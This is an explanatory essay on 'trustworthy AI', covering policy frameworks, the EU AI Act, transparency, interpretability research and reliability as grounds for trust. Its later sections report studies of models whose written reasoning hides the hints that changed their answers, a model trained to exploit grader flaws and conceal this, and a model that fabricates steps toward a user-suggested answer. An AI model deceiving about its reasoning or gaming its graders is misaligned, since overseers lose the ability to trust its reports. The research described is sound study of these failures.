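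The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, pays more attention to the people affected by AI outputs. Its AI principles, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, call for people harmed by an output to get the information they need to challenge it, and for systems to work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, recommended in 2021 that people be told when a decision rests on AI and be able to ask for the reasons. It also recommended that they get a meaningful explanation when the decision has serious or lasting effects. These provisions respond to the complaint that people are owed reasons even when a system is right, a complaint that evidence of reliability cannot answer.

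Company principles tend to be shorter than policy documents. IBM's *Principles for Trust and Transparency* (2018) say technology companies should be clear about who trains their systems, on what data, and what went into a recommendation. Microsoft has six principles, one of which pairs reliability with safety. Its 2022 internal standard requires product teams to determine the conditions in which a system should perform reliably and to inform customers of them. Google promised in 2018 to test its systems for safety and to offer "relevant explanations" and a chance to appeal. In February 2025, it replaced those principles with a set that still includes testing and monitoring but no longer lists uses that Google rules out, such as weapons. A company can change its principles at any time, so customers who rely on them also have to trust the company to keep them.

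### The EU AI Act and the American position

The EU turned much of its expert group's list into law with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Its purpose, stated in Article 1, is to improve the internal market and promote the "uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Apart from outright bans, its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those banks use to score loan applicants and some that police use to estimate whether a person will reoffend.

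The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as it is in use, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. The system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the outputs and use them properly. It must also have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider has to state in the instructions, though the Act gives no figure. The people who oversee the system must be able to override it and must know that people tend to rely on such outputs too readily. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can, in many cases, ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Most of these requirements concern records, testing and supervision, and none requires anyone to follow the steps inside a neural network.

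Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets these requirements, and then put the CE mark on it. For many of the uses on the Act's list, including credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself. Bareis, in *The trustification of AI*, doubts that profit-seeking companies will be strict with themselves and concludes that users will have to trust them. The system needs a new assessment if the provider later makes a change that it did not foresee in the first one and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many smaller updates don't need one, although they can also change the system's answers.

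These duties do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the postponement as the regulation's most consequential change. The rules for listed uses such as credit scoring will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

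Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing on the proposal for the European Parliament, that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready and that member states had been slow to name the authorities responsible. The Commission estimated that delaying the rules would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Industry groups welcomed the delay, and the European consumer organisation BEUC objected to it. Both sides have a point. A company can hardly prove that its system is "appropriately" accurate before anyone has settled how to measure that, but in the meantime banks are scoring borrowers who are protected only by older data-protection and consumer law.

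The United States has taken a different course. In December 2020, President Trump signed an order on trustworthy AI in the federal government, which said that adoption would depend significantly on public trust. President Biden's broader order of October 2023 called for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025, and three days later signed an order that makes American dominance in AI the aim. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still attributes slow adoption in fields such as health care partly to distrust. The plan proposes removing regulatory obstacles and developing better ways to evaluate AI systems, and recommends that NIST delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. Some sector-specific rules do address reliability. Ferrario and Hatherley describe how the Food and Drug Administration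 has makers of AI-based medical software specify in advance which changes they expect to make and how they will keep the product safe and effective.

### Does trust bring adoption, and adoption benefits?

The two American administrations and the EU have all reasoned that AI can do a great deal of good, but only if people use it, that people will use it only if they trust it, and that governments and companies should therefore make it trustworthy. The European Commission's White Paper of 2020, which Bareis quotes, calls trustworthiness "a prerequisite for its uptake". Reinhardt finds the same reasoning in an Australian government paper, which says AI could improve well-being, the economy and the environment, provided citizens trust it.

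The link between trust and use is weaker than this suggests. People watch what Netflix recommends without trusting the recommender, as Al argued, and they put up with automated telephone menus that they detest. Often the people a system affects don't choose it. In the NHS, for example, hospitals rather than patients adopted DERM, after NICE had looked at the evidence. Adoption of such systems depends on the confidence of a few officials and managers, who can ask for test results in a way that patients cannot. Public trust matters more where people can refuse, as when they decide whether to download an app.

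Making a system trustworthy may also fail to make people trust it. Reinhardt complains that many writers describe trust as something the trusted party can produce, when the other person has to grant it and can later withdraw it. Giving a system a human-sounding voice can win trust more easily than making it trustworthy, and Hasselbalch, who sat on the EU expert group, and Søe note that good public relations can do the same. A company that wants trustworthiness only to increase adoption therefore has little reason to improve its testing rather than its advertising.

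The benefits of adoption depend on what people adopt. If a skin-cancer network works less well on dark skin, a campaign that persuades more dark-skinned patients to rely on it will do harm. The benefits also depend on who uses the AI. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who was also in the expert group, writes that good and robust AI makes unethical behaviour more effective when an untrustworthy company or government uses it (extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*).

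Defenders of the reasoning can reply that distrust does harm too. Bareis mentions boycotts, wasted money and the rejection of useful applications. If people refuse an accurate screening test because of a scandal about some other system, some may die of cancers it would have found. That is a good reason to help people trust the systems that deserve it, but not to raise trust in general. Bareis himself values distrustful citizens as watchdogs who notice bad systems and empty rhetoric.

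Reinhardt agrees with the documents that trust is a means and has no value in itself, but she objects that their writers overlook its dangers. She argues that nobody should lure or trick people into trusting, however much they would gain from it. She suggests that societies may need "institutionalized distrust" more than trust, in the form of binding standards and compulsory audits and monitoring. These would give a company a reason to test its system properly even if its customers never thought about trust. Democracies already treat their own governments with this kind of distrust, through separate branches that check one another.

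### One word for many demands

Reinhardt's other main complaint is that "trustworthy" has come to cover nearly everything good. The documents connect it with safety, privacy, fairness, human rights, economic growth and the environment, but no principle appears in every document as a condition of trustworthiness. She calls the result an "intellectual land of plenty", where people can have everything at once without conflict.

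These demands conflict in practice. Jobin and colleagues give the example of fairness and privacy. Developers need larger and more diverse data to remove bias from a system, but people also want control over their data. This conflict arose over the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, where each side could have said it was defending trustworthy AI. According to Niestadt, the Commission proposed to let providers and users of AI systems process sensitive personal data, in exceptional cases and with safeguards, to detect and correct bias. The EU's data-protection authorities asked for strict limits, and a European doctors' organisation wanted to allow such processing only where strictly necessary.

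When a document doesn't rank its principles, developers can pick the ones that suit them, and users cannot tell which. Reinhardt says writers could shorten the list, rank the principles in a fixed order, or question whether "trustworthiness" is the right notion for AI, but doesn't choose among these options.

"Trustworthy" is defensible as a broad heading as long as people look at the separate results under it. Doctors speak of a patient's "health" without supposing that a single test measures it, and NIST lists its characteristics separately and expects organisations to make trade-offs among them. But if an organisation reports only that its AI is trustworthy, a buyer can't tell whether the system did well on accuracy or on privacy, and the two are not interchangeable for someone deciding whether to act on an output.

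### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense and also objected to it on political grounds. Freiman quotes him calling it "a marketing narrative invented by industry, a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers". According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, he uses "ethics washing" to mean that companies take part in ethical debates to postpone or prevent legal regulation, because they can carry on as before while the debate lasts.

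His evidence comes partly from the make-up of the expert group. In slides for a European Parliament event, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 people from companies and only four philosophers among its 52 members. Haggstrom (2019) shares his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The two had worked together on passages that were left out of the final text. But companies were not responsible for everything Metzinger disliked. AlgorithmWatch reports that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, were among those who threatened to leave if the guidelines discussed certain long-term risks, which ended up in a footnote.

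At a conference that Times Higher Education covered, Metzinger called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" but also the "best thing we have on the planet right now". Later events partly count against his charge. If the debate was meant to prevent regulation, it failed, because the EU adopted a binding law five years after the guidelines and drew on them in writing it. The law prohibits some uses of AI outright, and the 2026 amendment added two more prohibitions, according to an independent guide also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*. But the first duties for high-risk AI will take effect more than eight years after the guidelines, and industry groups lobbied for the latest delay. Nobody can say how soon the duties would have come without an ethics debate, or whether there would have been a law at all.

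The charge of ethics washing is also about motive, but a requirement can protect people whatever its supporters intended. A company that publishes its error rates only to impress customers still gives them useful information. Ethics washing does the most harm when a company's principles include no commitments that outsiders could check, as is the case in many of the non-binding documents that Corrêa and colleagues reviewed.

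### Trustworthy or acceptably risky?

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the EU confuses being trustworthy with posing an acceptable risk. The Act sorts systems by risk and requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce the risks until it judges the remaining ones acceptable. A system that meets this requirement may then go on the market as trustworthy AI.

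Laux and colleagues think this oversimplifies trust. A system either passes the assessment or fails, while trust comes in degrees and differs from one person to another. Trust also depends on things the assessment leaves out, such as people's opinion of the authority using the system. Someone the welfare office has treated badly may have good reason to distrust its new fraud detector, even if it has a CE mark. So the EU cannot count on the Act to produce trust, and people may trust AI systems more or less than they should. Bareis has a similar complaint. He finds no definition of trust anywhere in the EU's framework, and describes its reasoning as slightly circular, in that AI becomes trustworthy because the EU has dealt with it.

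Ferrario and Hatherley offer a possible reply. They read the Act as using correct functioning in a particular context as a stand-in for trustworthiness. A regulator can check whether a system meets stated requirements for accuracy, oversight and security, but not whether it deserves trust in any richer sense. Laws on lifts work the same way, and most people are content with them. On this reading, the Act sets a minimum, and removing the word "trustworthy" from it would not change any of the duties it imposes.

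That seems right about the duties, but the word "trustworthy" still affects what people think they are getting. The CE mark on a credit-scoring system will mean that the bank's supplier has declared that the system meets the requirements, often after checking this itself. A borrower who reads "trustworthy" may think that someone independent has confirmed that the scores are right.

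## Verifying how a system works

A borrower who wanted independent confirmation of her credit score could ask an expert to examine the system that produced it. With full access, the expert might learn a lot about it and still be unable to tell her why she got that score. Knowing how a system works can mean several things, and people can know one without the others.

### Creel's three kinds of transparency

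In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules the system uses to turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program's code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran once on particular hardware with particular data. None of these guarantees the others. Two programmers may write the same algorithm in different code, and a scientist who has read every line may still miss a fault in one run. Creel gives the example of telescopes on high-altitude balloons, where cosmic rays flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data.

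Even programs written by hand can lack functional transparency. Climate models join separate models of oceans, ice and clouds, and programmers add patches to make the parts work together. The patches have no basis in climate theory, so over the years it gets harder to say what algorithm the whole program follows.

Engineers can trace a photograph through the mole network layer by layer, so in a limited sense they know how its code works. They also know the algorithm that trained it. They lack functional transparency because they don't know the rule that training produced, including which features of a mole raise its score and by how much. Run transparency is the easiest to get. A hospital can record which version of the network scored a mole, which phone took the picture and whether anyone had drawn on the skin. If scores jump the month a clinic changes its lenses, those records may be more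 useful than any account of the network's internal workings.

A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, poses different problems. Training adjusts it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. To write a reply, it predicts one token, adds it to the text and repeats. For some models, anyone can download the program and the weights. But the same weights are used for translation, arithmetic and medical advice, so someone could work out how the model adds and still know nothing about how it diagnoses illness. It is also hard to reconstruct how a model produced a particular reply, which may depend on instructions the company placed before the user's question, web pages the system fetched and a random choice among likely tokens. Users usually see only part of this.

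Some philosophers concluded that complex programs cannot be fully transparent and that people should judge them by their results. Creel replies that partial transparency is often enough for a particular purpose, as long as people know which kind they need.

### Measuring the influence of inputs

An analyst can learn part of a system's rule without access to its code by changing the inputs and observing the output. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) uses this method to measure how much each input influences the output. In its hypothetical example, a moving company's software approves 20% of the women who apply. Women can on average lift less than men, so gender and lifting ability both correlate with rejection, and an analyst wants to know which one the software uses. He replaces the gender in each woman's file with a random value and runs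 the software again, and the number of women approved stays the same. When he replaces lifting ability instead, approvals rise by 20%. He concludes that the software uses lifting ability and that gender has no influence of its own.

The influence of an input *i* on a quantity *Q* is the difference that the replacement makes:

influence(*i*) = *Q*(real inputs) − *Q*(same inputs, but with *i* drawn at random from the population)

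*Q* might be the share of women approved, or the probability that one particular person gets a certain label.

Drawing *i* at random breaks its link with the other inputs, so the measure can isolate the influence of *i* when correlation cannot. Datta and colleagues trained two classifiers on arrest data, one with gender among its inputs and one without. The correlation between gender and the output was 0.265 for the first and 0.253 for the second. The influence measure was 0.135 for the first and zero for the second.

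Inputs can also act together. Suppose a bank approves only people who are over 30 and earn over €40,000. Half the population meets each condition, independently of the other. The bank refuses a 25-year-old who earns €20,000. Replacing only her age or only her income changes nothing, since she still fails the other condition, but replacing both gets her approved a quarter of the time. Datta and colleagues handle such cases with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among players. It averages the difference an input makes over every order in which the analyst could replace the inputs. Age makes no difference if replaced first and a difference of 1/4 if replaced second, so its share is 1/8, and income's share is the same.

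They then applied the method to a man they call Mr. X, who comes from a standard set of US census data. They had trained a classifier on this data to predict whether a person's income was high or low. The classifier was a demonstration, though they note that a bank could use something similar. Mr. X is 23, comes from Vietnam, left school in the 11th grade, works in a repair trade and has never married. He also reported capital gains of more than $14,000. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 count as low-income in the data, yet the classifier labeled him low-income. He might suspect that his ethnicity or country of origin was the reason. The researchers produced a transparency report, a chart with one bar for each input, which showed that the inputs that contributed most to the label were his marital status, his relationship (his place in the household, recorded as someone's child)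 and his education.

Mr. X can now check whether those entries in his file are correct, which may be more useful to him than a description of the algorithm. But Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, distinguish between identifying the attributes that a system used and explaining how it used them. His chart does only the first, so he can't tell from it whether finishing school would have changed the result. The chart also doesn't rule out discrimination by the classifier. Across the census data, marital status contributed more than sex did to the gap between the results for men and women, so an input that looks neutral can put one group at a disadvantage. Random replacement can also create people who could not exist, such as a woman listed as a husband, and the classifier's treatment of them may have little to do with how it treats real applicants.

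Another classifier, trained on a survey of young Americans, predicted that a Mr. Z had a history of arrests, although he had no history of drug use or smoking, both strong predictors. The same method showed that his race, age and gender had the most influence on the prediction.

The method is less useful for photographs, where a single pixel has little effect and no meaning of its own. LIME, a tool Creel discusses, works on both pictures and text. It makes many altered copies of one input, for instance by hiding patches of a picture or leaving words out of a patient's notes. It then records the system's output for each copy and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. If the system diagnosed flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Creel considers this real but partial knowledge of the system's rule. She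 also calls it "an ersatz explanation", since the system may have weighed thousands of small factors and never used such a list.

### Models that people can read

Sheh and Monteath call explanations produced outside the decision process post-hoc rationalisation. They point out that infinitely many explanations can fit one decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through one point, and that users may be unable to tell which explanation describes the actual process. They think a plausible reason may be enough for someone puzzled by a service robot's behaviour, but an accident investigator needs the actual one. A decision tree provides the actual reason because it is a series of yes-or-no questions, and the path a case takes through them is both the decision process and the explanation.

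The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should build models they can read from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She reasoned that an explanation that always agreed with the black box could replace it. If the explanation sometimes disagrees, it is wrong about the system in those cases, and users don't know which cases they are.

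Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. When the data come in meaningful columns, such as age and number of past offences, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. In one of her examples, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check whether a rule applies to him. He can also object that nobody should stay in jail for being a 19-year-old man, which would be harder to do if the same rule were hidden in a neural network.

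Her argument extends less clearly to the mole network. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, so a dermatologist could see which earlier moles a new one resembled. But the network still learns what counts as a resemblance, and nobody can read that part. A model can also be too big for a person to follow even if each step is readable. Creel cites Zachary Lipton's requirement that a person be able to go through every calculation in a reasonable time, which a decision tree with 10,000 branches would fail. For language models, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to make networks easier to follow by training them with far fewer connections, but the leading chatbots are still black boxes.

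### Tracing features in a language model

Other researchers look for readable parts inside ordinary language models, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Individual neurons, the small units that do a network's calculations, are hard to interpret because each usually plays a role in several unrelated tasks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore built a substitute for the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the company Anthropic. The substitute approximately reproduces what the neurons do, using 30 million "features" of which only a few are active at a time. The researchers labelled features by reading the texts that activated them. One feature might respond to Texas and another to capital cities. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the next word, and kept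 only the most important connections.

Lindsey and colleagues had a language model complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Their diagram of connections ran from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, with a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The diagram describes a substitute for the model, so it is only a hypothesis about the model itself. To test it, they suppressed the model's Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which should not have happened if it had only memorised the sentence about Dallas.

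Their study of addition suggests why it isn't enough to ask the model how it got an answer. When it computed 36 + 59, one group of features represented a sum somewhere near 92. Another represented that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combined, they gave 95. The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer, and it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the 95 again in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic says the model's explanation may differ from its method because it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

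In a medical example, the researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt had not mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's most likely suggestion became loss of appetite, which fits an alternative diagnosis involving the bile ducts.

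Lindsey and colleagues say that these examples are selected successes. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the model's workings. It doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on, and nobody can interpret the substitute model's errors. Anthropic says a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work to understand, which would be too slow for a hospital to audit even one day of chatbot advice.

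Researchers have developed many more methods since then, but Barez and colleagues still write in November 2026 that people neither understand how neural networks work nor reliably control what they do. They warn that partial understanding can lead to false confidence. Researchers can now use interpretability to get good evidence that a particular feature contributes to an answer, but they can't show that nothing else contributes, so they can't rule out hidden reasons.

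### Whether written reasoning states the real causes

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the chain of thought faithfully stated what caused the answer, any reader could check how the model reached it. Researchers test whether it does by asking a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it.

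In 2025 Chen and colleagues ran such a test with six kinds of hint. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a detailed account may still be unfaithful. Chen and colleagues also found that when further training led models to exploit hints more, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

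Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He used 300 questions from a general knowledge test and 198 from a graduate-level science test. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs, and hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of them. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. The models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to someone's opinion (53.9%). A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who read only the answers would usually miss them.

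These figures depend on how the cases are classified. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The tests also cover only the causes that researchers planted, so a model could mention every hint but leave out other causes of its answer. Still, even the best model in Young's test failed to mention the hint about one time in ten, and most people reading a chain of thought have no planted hint to look for.

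Researchers also test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, and if the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that the results varied considerably between tasks, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) relates this variation to task difficulty. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the model's internal state into words at each token of the reasoning, then train a classifier on those words to detect where the written reasoning goes wrong.

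Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that an unfaithful chain of thought can still warn of bad behaviour, because it doesn't have to match the computation exactly to do so. If a model writes that it will cheat on a test, that is good evidence that something is wrong, but an innocent chain of thought is much weaker evidence that all is well. Models may also be able to report some of what goes on inside them. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that certain states in a language model's middle layers are open to report. The calculations a model used to add 36 and 59 apparently were not open to report.

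### Reasons to look inside

Knowing how a system works can reveal that it reached a right answer for a wrong reason, before the same reason leads to a wrong answer. Creel describes how Google researchers altered random images step by step until a network classed them as dumbbells. The resulting images contained weights and arms lifting them. The researchers suspected that the network had never seen a dumbbell without an arm. They could hardly have learned this from its correct answers. Creel adds that calling this a fault was partly the researchers' choice, since dumbbells exist for people to lift.

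Knowing how a system works matters most where nobody can check its outputs. At the Large Hadron Collider, physicists keep records of only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. If an opaque network chose which to keep, nobody could look at what it had discarded, just as doctors rarely biopsy moles that score low for cancer risk. People can also find faults without knowing how a system works. Cosmologists discovered previously unknown coding errors in two standard programs by comparing the programs' results.

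A system may also have been trained to conceal its reasons. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the automated grader used in its training, and not to reveal this when asked. A feature for those flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tried. One of the model's odd habits was to follow a poem with a verse about having written it. Suppressing the feature and others like it cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and an auditor often would not.

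Another reason for transparency is the complaint that the people a system affects deserve reasons even when it is right. This complaint has more force for loans and jobs than for moles, because a rejected applicant can often act on the reasons. Datta and colleagues mention that she may find a mistake in her file, discover discrimination, or learn what to change before she applies again. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, similarly argue that a yes or no is not enough in fraud detection, and that people need to know which factors led the system to flag a transaction and how confident the prediction is.

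European law gives people some of this. The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions and lets them contest the result. Scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who had been denied a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell them how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to what Datta and colleagues calculate.

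In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford warn that people sometimes assume that being able to see a system means being able to understand and govern it. Knowing the reasons for a rejection helps an applicant only if someone has to listen when she disputes them.

### Checking the explanation

Durán and Pozzi object that an explaining tool needs its own justification. Suppose LIME's output indicates that the mole network responded to the mole's border. The explanation may leave something out, or someone may have set LIME up to give convenient results, as a bank might when explaining its own loan decisions. A second tool could check LIME, but it would need checking too. Durán and Pozzi see two ways to stop this regress. The first is to keep adding checks until people reach a tool simple enough to audit themselves, which Durán and Pozzi consider impractical. It would also require showing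 that the justification survives every step back to the original system. The second is to take a leap of faith and accept some tool as reliable without further reason.

Some tools for verifying a system are easy to check themselves. To measure influence, researchers replace an entry in a file, run the system again and count the results. A regulator with access to the system can repeat this. Researchers can also test a tool on a case where they already know the answer. Datta and colleagues assigned random postcodes to the people in their data, then altered the outcomes so that everyone in a protected group got a negative result in some postcodes. Because they had planted this discrimination, they could tell whether the tool detected it. The measured influence of gender rose almost linearly as they increased the share of such postcodes.

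Researchers can test claims about the inside of a network by intervening on the model, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they swapped Texas for California. Anyone can see that the answer changed, even if they doubt the diagram. But such experiments may establish less than researchers claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that other circuits may produce the same behaviour, and that a mechanism found with some prompts may not operate with others. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section setting out the assumptions its causal claims depended on. Many instead reported good scores on some measure, which Lin and Liu argue is not enough to identify a cause. A check of 30 papers by two people gave similar results.

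These replies also lend some support to Durán and Pozzi. People who accept an explaining tool because it did well in tests are relying on its record, which is the same kind of justification that computational reliabilism offers for believing the original system. Probably trust in both the tool and the mole network can be justified this way, and their records can reveal different mistakes.

The regress is more worrying because false explanations can be hard to spot. The reply about carrying the 1, for example, is just what a teacher would expect to hear. Lindsey and colleagues found a worse case when they asked the model to work out the cosine of a large number. Its written reasoning referred to a calculation, but they saw no evidence of one among the active features. When they included an answer that the user had supposedly worked out by hand, the model worked backwards from it to find steps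 that would lead there. Each time they changed the suggested answer, the reasoning ended at the new one. With an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model got the right answer whatever they suggested. An ordinary user could also vary the suggestion, since this needs no access to the model's insides.

### A true explanation of a doubtful label

Even a true explanation may not tell the doctor whether to believe the label. Suppose she knows that the network called a mole a melanoma because it was asymmetrical and more than 6 mm across. Durán and Pozzi point out that this doesn't show the label is correct. Some harmless moles are also large and asymmetrical. The network that sorted ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals is a clearer case. Someone could list every facial measurement it used and still have no reason to believe any of its labels. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs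 a Logic of Inference* (2026) similarly tells scientists that a mechanism they find in a model can suggest hypotheses about the world, but that they still have to test these by the methods of their own field.

An explanation can help a reader who knows the subject judge whether the label is right. A dermatologist who learns that the network responded to a ruler beside the mole has good reason to disregard the score. If it responded to asymmetry, she can take the score more seriously, because she knows from other patients that melanomas are often asymmetrical. The score could still be wrong for other reasons, so a good explanation isn't enough to accept it, though a bad one may be enough to reject it.

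Mr. X can check the classifier's prediction without an explanation because he knows what he earns. A bank that had only his chart would know that his marital status had counted heavily, but it would still have to ask for his payslips to check whether the prediction was right.

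## Relying on a system's record without understanding it

The bank could also check the classifier's past predictions against a few thousand customers' payslips. If nearly all of them were right, the bank would have some reason to believe the next prediction, even without seeing another payslip or knowing why marital status counts so heavily. Much of medicine relies on the same kind of evidence.

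### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable, using aspirin and lithium as examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. When London wrote, they had been using lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and nobody was yet sure why it helps.

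He grants that experts in some fields should be able to explain their decisions. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will carry its load, because engineers have good models of nearly all the factors involved. Medical researchers know far less about causes, so their explanations are often less certain than the results they are meant to explain. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the plausible theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers hoped would protect them. They developed more lung cancer than the control group, and more of them died.

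London concludes that where people know little about causes, careful testing is a better guide than explanation. A hospital that chooses a readable model over a more accurate opaque one will miss some diagnoses the other would have caught, and the explanations it gets may be of little use. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". He also doubts that doctors can meet the same standard of explanation. A doctor who adjusts a treatment to a patient's age and other illnesses may be unable to say what she based the adjustment on, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently.

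The comparison with drugs is imperfect. Aspirin is always the same molecule, but a company can replace a neural network overnight. Tests of diagnostic AI often measure only how well its outputs match a set of labels, whereas drug trials usually measure what happens to patients. A correct diagnosis doesn't help a patient if her doctor ignores it, and London's critics argue that doctors may ignore systems they can't interpret. If so, a slightly less accurate system that doctors understand could save more lives.

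London's conditions partly answer this. He wants hospitals to use a system only for the exact task it was tested on. He also wants developers to test it on data from several places, and researchers to then compare it with usual care in trials that follow patients and record outcomes that matter to them. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the wider debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. DERM discharges patients without a dermatologist, so it seems closer to the use the review discourages than a network that advises a doctor.

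### Three kinds of evidence

London writes about medicine, but computational reliabilism applies the same idea to algorithms in general. *Grounds for trust* developed it for computer simulations, starting from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso gives you reason to expect another tomorrow if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine made it by luck. Reliability is therefore a tendency to get things right, and past successes are only evidence of it.

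Unlike Goldman, *Grounds for trust* requires people to know that the process is reliable, because scientists have to be able to defend the methods they rely on. Their defence may depend on other methods, which must be reliable too. For example, nobody should believe a simulation that starts from random numbers if the program generating them is faulty. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of methods ends, which leaves them with a regress much like the one Durán and Pozzi later raised against explaining tools.

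Durán and Jongsma applied the view to medical AI in 2021. Durán has since sorted the evidence for reliability into three types of "reliability indicator". One is technical performance, which covers error rates, data quality, checks against real cases and the past success of similar methods. This evidence can also count against a system, as in Durán's example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses because of software faults. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, operators couldn't understand the error messages, and the machine had no independent safety mechanism in case the software failed.

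Another indicator is scientific practice, or how well the system fits with what people in the field already know. Durán imagines a version of the drug-discovery system BenevolentAI that finds patterns in data but contains no information about links between genes and diseases or how drugs act. If this version also suggested baricitinib for COVID-19, researchers would have less reason to believe it than they had to believe the real system. They would need to fit the suggestion into existing knowledge of the disease and see how the drug performed in clinical trials.

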